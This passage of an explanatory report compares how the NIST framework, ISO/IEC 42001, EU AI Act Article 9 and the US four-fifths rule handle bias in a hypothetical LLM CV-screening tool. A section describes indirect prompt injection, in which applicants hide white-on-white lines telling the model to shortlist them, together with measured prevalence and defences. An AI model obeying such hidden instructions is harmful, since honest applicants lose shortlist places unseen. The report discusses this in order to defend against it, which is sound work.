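The company therefore needs a number, and it won't find one in the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or Article 9.

### Under the NIST framework

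The test belongs under Measure 2.11, on fairness. The closest action in the Generative AI Profile, MS-2.11-002, is to measure how a system performs for different groups. NIST lists several metrics for this, including demographic parity, which compares selection rates as the company's ratio does, and equal opportunity, which compares them only among qualified people.

The choice of metric can reverse the result. Suppose 375 people in group A and 180 in group B are qualified, and the changed version shortlists only qualified people. It then shortlists 80% of the qualified people in group A and 86% of those in group B, so group B is ahead on equal opportunity but still behind on demographic parity. NIST leaves the choice to the company and gives no pass mark for either metric.

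The company sets its own criterion under Map 1.5. The profile's action on launch thresholds, GV-1.3-002, covers this step but lacks the harmful bias tag, so a team that filtered the table for bias would miss it. NIST also admits in a footnote that it is difficult to choose a baseline when the harm is a gap between groups. For example, if human recruiters had been shortlisting group B at a ratio of 0.65, even the tool's first version would have been an improvement.

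The profile is more helpful on causes and mitigations. MS-2.11-004 includes searching for data that can stand in for group membership, which could have led the company to the employment gaps. MG-2.2-004 suggests re-sampling, re-ranking and adversarial training. The company's own change treats every applicant alike, but re-ranking needs care in hiring because moving people up a list based on their race or sex may be unlawful.

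The company should document its tolerance, its test results and the remaining gap. No one outside the company has to read these records, and the framework has no penalty for a company that ignores its own tolerance.

### Under ISO/IEC 42001

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must set a risk criterion (clause 6.1.1) before it can be certified. The impact assessment (6.1.4) should identify the gap between the groups, which the company must then consider in its risk assessment (6.1.2). The test would be evidence for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation.

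Annex A has controls on data quality and preparation, but none specifies how to reduce unequal selection rates. The company would have to add its own measure, removing employment dates, to the treatment plan. It would also complete the Statement of Applicability, and a designated manager would accept the remaining gap in writing.

An outside auditor would check that the company followed this process, whichever criterion it chose. The manager can sign off on the changed version if the criterion is 0.80, but at 0.90 the company has to improve the tool or document a change to the criterion. If it launched the tool without doing either, the auditor would have grounds to report a nonconformity, and the company could eventually lose its certificate.

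### Under Article 9

Recruitment is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the software company, as the provider, will have to comply with the rules for those uses from 2 December 2027. It must set its threshold before it tests the tool for discrimination, so it can't choose 0.80 after seeing a result of 0.86.

The company chooses that threshold itself, because the draft standard, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, specifies no acceptable level. The company also checks its own compliance, but a national authority can later disagree, and a breach can bring a fine.

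A ratio of 0.86 may not be enough, even though it meets the criterion of 0.80. Suppose the provider's engineers know that the model also favours applicants who played certain sports, and that hiding hobbies would raise the ratio to 0.92 without making the shortlist less accurate. On a plain reading of Article 9, the provider has to make that change before it turns to controls, such as having a recruiter review a sample of rejected CVs.

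### A number from outside: the four-fifths guideline

The company could borrow a criterion from US employment law. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contain a rule of thumb for adverse impact, which occurs when a hiring practice puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes the rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's first version, at 0.70, is below that threshold, and the changed version is above it.

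The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, addressed AI selection tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023). A selection-rate ratio above 0.80 doesn't guarantee that a tool is lawful. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts have sometimes wanted other statistical tests as well.

One such test asks whether chance could explain the gap. It divides the difference between the two rates by the amount that random variation would typically produce, using the overall shortlisting rate of 26.6%:

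(0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.266 × 0.734 × (1/1,000 + 1/600)) = 3.9.

A result of 1.96 or more is conventionally significant, so chance is a poor explanation for the first version's gap. The changed version scores 1.8, just below that threshold. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, it would have scored 2.5. The ratio would still pass at 0.86, but the gap would be statistically significant.

The changed version's pass is also uncertain. With this many applicants, the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 0.73 to 1.02, so the true ratio could easily be below 0.80. At the same rates, the company would need roughly 8,000 applications to rule that out. These should be new applications, because the company designed the change around the flaws it found in the first 1,600.

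A tool can also pass the ratio test despite a large difference in rejection rates. One that shortlisted 95% of group A and 77% of group B would pass with a ratio of 0.81, although it rejected members of group B almost five times as often.

The guidelines' official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has since removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review.

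The law firm Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. Employers can still be liable for adverse impact. The company may keep using 0.80, but it will need a better justification than the guideline's age, and an EU authority doesn't have to accept it.

### How large the gaps are in real tools

The invented gap of nine percentage points is larger than the gaps found in most experiments. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023 chose people with typically White names 2.1 points more often than people with typically Black names. The later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by at most 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

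However, these name tests would miss the fault in the invented tool, because both profiles in a pair have the same employment history and a model that penalises employment gaps would penalise both equally. A company also needs to test how the model responds to everything else in a CV that differs between groups.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that found a larger gap. Once the prompts included realistic context, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this, so a company that tries to fix its tool by telling the model to be fair has to run the test again.

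The best evidence from real applicants comes from an older technology. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that passed through pymetrics, a company whose algorithms scored people on how they played online games. Across all jobs, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is comfortably above 0.80. But 10.6% of individual positions had a ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. In architecture and engineering the ratio was 0.65, though this covered only eight positions.

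This happened even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. The invented company should therefore test its tool separately for each kind of job. It may struggle to get the data, since about 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics records had not reported their race.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tested AI agents and found a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 in one of 34 comparisons. In that comparison, the agent selected 50% of profiles with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so it is weak evidence about any tool in use, and the paper notes that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error. The result does suggest that a company shouldn't assume which group a tool will disadvantage.

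Even if a shortlist is fair, later steps such as setting salaries may not be, and a company that measured only shortlisting would not find the problem. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries from CVs with the same qualifications but different names, pronouns and descriptive wording. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

One company's test data also can't reveal which applicants similar tools reject everywhere. NIST's profile mentions this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in GV-1.3-005. Bommasani and colleagues report that 4% of those who applied for ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than expected by chance.

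Hiring tools also carry legal risk. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells widely used screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Hidden instructions in a CV

The second hazard is that an applicant can add a line to their CV, in white type on a white background, telling the model to shortlist them. A recruiter who opens the file won't see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. This is an indirect form of prompt injection, the attack at the top of OWASP's list.

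*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs and found hidden text of this kind in about 1%. At that rate, 1,600 applications would include about 16 such CVs. More than 90% of the hidden passages gave no instructions and only added material such as skills or invented experience. Only one or two of the 16 would therefore contain instructions, and a filter that looked only for instructions would miss the others.

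OWASP's general advice to limit the damage is less useful here because the harm is the ranking itself. A recruiter who reads the shortlisted CVs may notice an unqualified applicant, but won't see the honest applicant who lost a place on the shortlist as a result.

It is better to keep the hidden text from the model. The tool could give the model an image of each page, so that the model reads only what a recruiter can see. That wouldn't stop an instruction in ordinary type, so the company would still need to limit the model's ability to follow commands in a CV. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes the underlying weakness as the model receiving candidates' text as instructions, however the text is hidden. Its benchmark covers nine ways of hiding text and counts an attack as successful only if the screening result changes. The company can therefore measure how many attacks succeed, but it again has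 to decide how many are too many.

The filter could also bring back the first hazard. Some programs accidentally add invisible text to the CVs they produce. If members of group B used such a program more often, rejecting every flagged CV would widen the gap between the groups. The company should send flagged CVs to a person and recalculate the ratio after adding the filter.

NIST's profile includes prompt injection in its action on adversarial testing, MS-2.7-007. ISO/IEC 42001 has no specific control for it, so the company would have to identify it in its own risk assessment. Prompt injection should count as foreseeable misuse under Article 9 of the Act, since it turns up in one CV in a hundred. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their results.

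### Why a frontier safety framework would not apply

Neither hazard would trigger a safety framework such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Under these frameworks, the developer of the underlying model tests whether the model's capabilities reach thresholds for catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons. An unfair shortlist or an applicant who cheats is far below that level of harm, and would stay below it even if thousands of employers used the tool.

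Bias also doesn't rise with a model's abilities in the way those frameworks assume danger does. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model was the only one that favoured White names. Among Meta's models, a small one had the largest racial gap of all 14 models tested, while a much bigger one had no clear gap. If the hiring tool ran on a model that its developer rates as dangerous for hacking, the safeguards against hacking would not help group B.

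### The results side by side

The first two columns after the name are about the gap between the groups. The Canadian row describes a hypothetical federal department that uses a comparable tool for decisions the directive covers, because private employers are exempt.

| Framework | Evidence on the gap | Who sets the limit | Mitigations named | Records | Who checks, and what follows from failure | Hidden instructions |
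|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Measure 2.11; MS-2.11-002 | The company | Re-sampling, re-ranking, adversarial training | Risk tolerance, test results, residual risk | No required outside check; no penalty | Adversarial testing, MS-2.7-007 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4; control A.6.2.4 | The company | Controls on data, none specific to selection rates | Criteria, assessments, Statement of Applicability, treatment plan, manager's acceptance | Paid auditor; nonconformity, possible loss of certificate | No specific control |
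| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Paragraphs 2 and 6 to 8 | The provider, whose choice an authority can challenge | Redesign, then controls, then information and training | Risk management and test documentation | The provider, then possibly an authority; fines | Foreseeable misuse; also Article 15 |
| Canada's assessment | Bias tests before launch | Nobody; the score decides who approves the system | Peer review from Level II, human decision from Level III | Published questionnaire | Peer reviewers and senior officials, depending on the level | Not part of the score for bias |
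| China's framework | No specific test | Nobody | Secure development standards, ethics reviews | None specified for bias | No required check; voluntary | Outside the row on bias |
| OWASP's LLM list | None on selection rates | Nobody | Defences against prompt injection | None required | No required check; voluntary | The top risk on the list |
| Developers' safety frameworks | None | The developer, for catastrophic harm only | None for either hazard | None for either hazard | Not triggered | Not a threshold |

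The frameworks differ most in what happens to a company with a lenient criterion. Suppose a competitor sells a similar tool with a ratio of 0.70 and has set its limit at 0.70. It can document that choice under the NIST framework, and it can pass an ISO audit if it has broken no law and kept its records in order. The more careful company, which set its limit at 0.90 and reached 0.86, risks a nonconformity, so a company that wants an easy audit has a reason to set a low limit.

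Article 9 weakens that incentive because the competitor would also have to explain why it hadn't made a simple change that raised the ratio to 0.86. An authority could point to the careful company's tool as proof that the change was feasible. But the authority would have to ask for the file, and most rejected applicants will never know enough to complain.

The frameworks also differ in which hazards they help a company find. A security team that began with OWASP's list would quickly find the hidden instructions but might never calculate a selection rate. If the team began with the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001, it would probably find the gap between the groups but could miss the hidden instructions. The NIST profile covers both hazards, in rows MS-2.11-002 and MS-2.7-007, and a company could use those rows to plan its tests even if it sold only in the EU.
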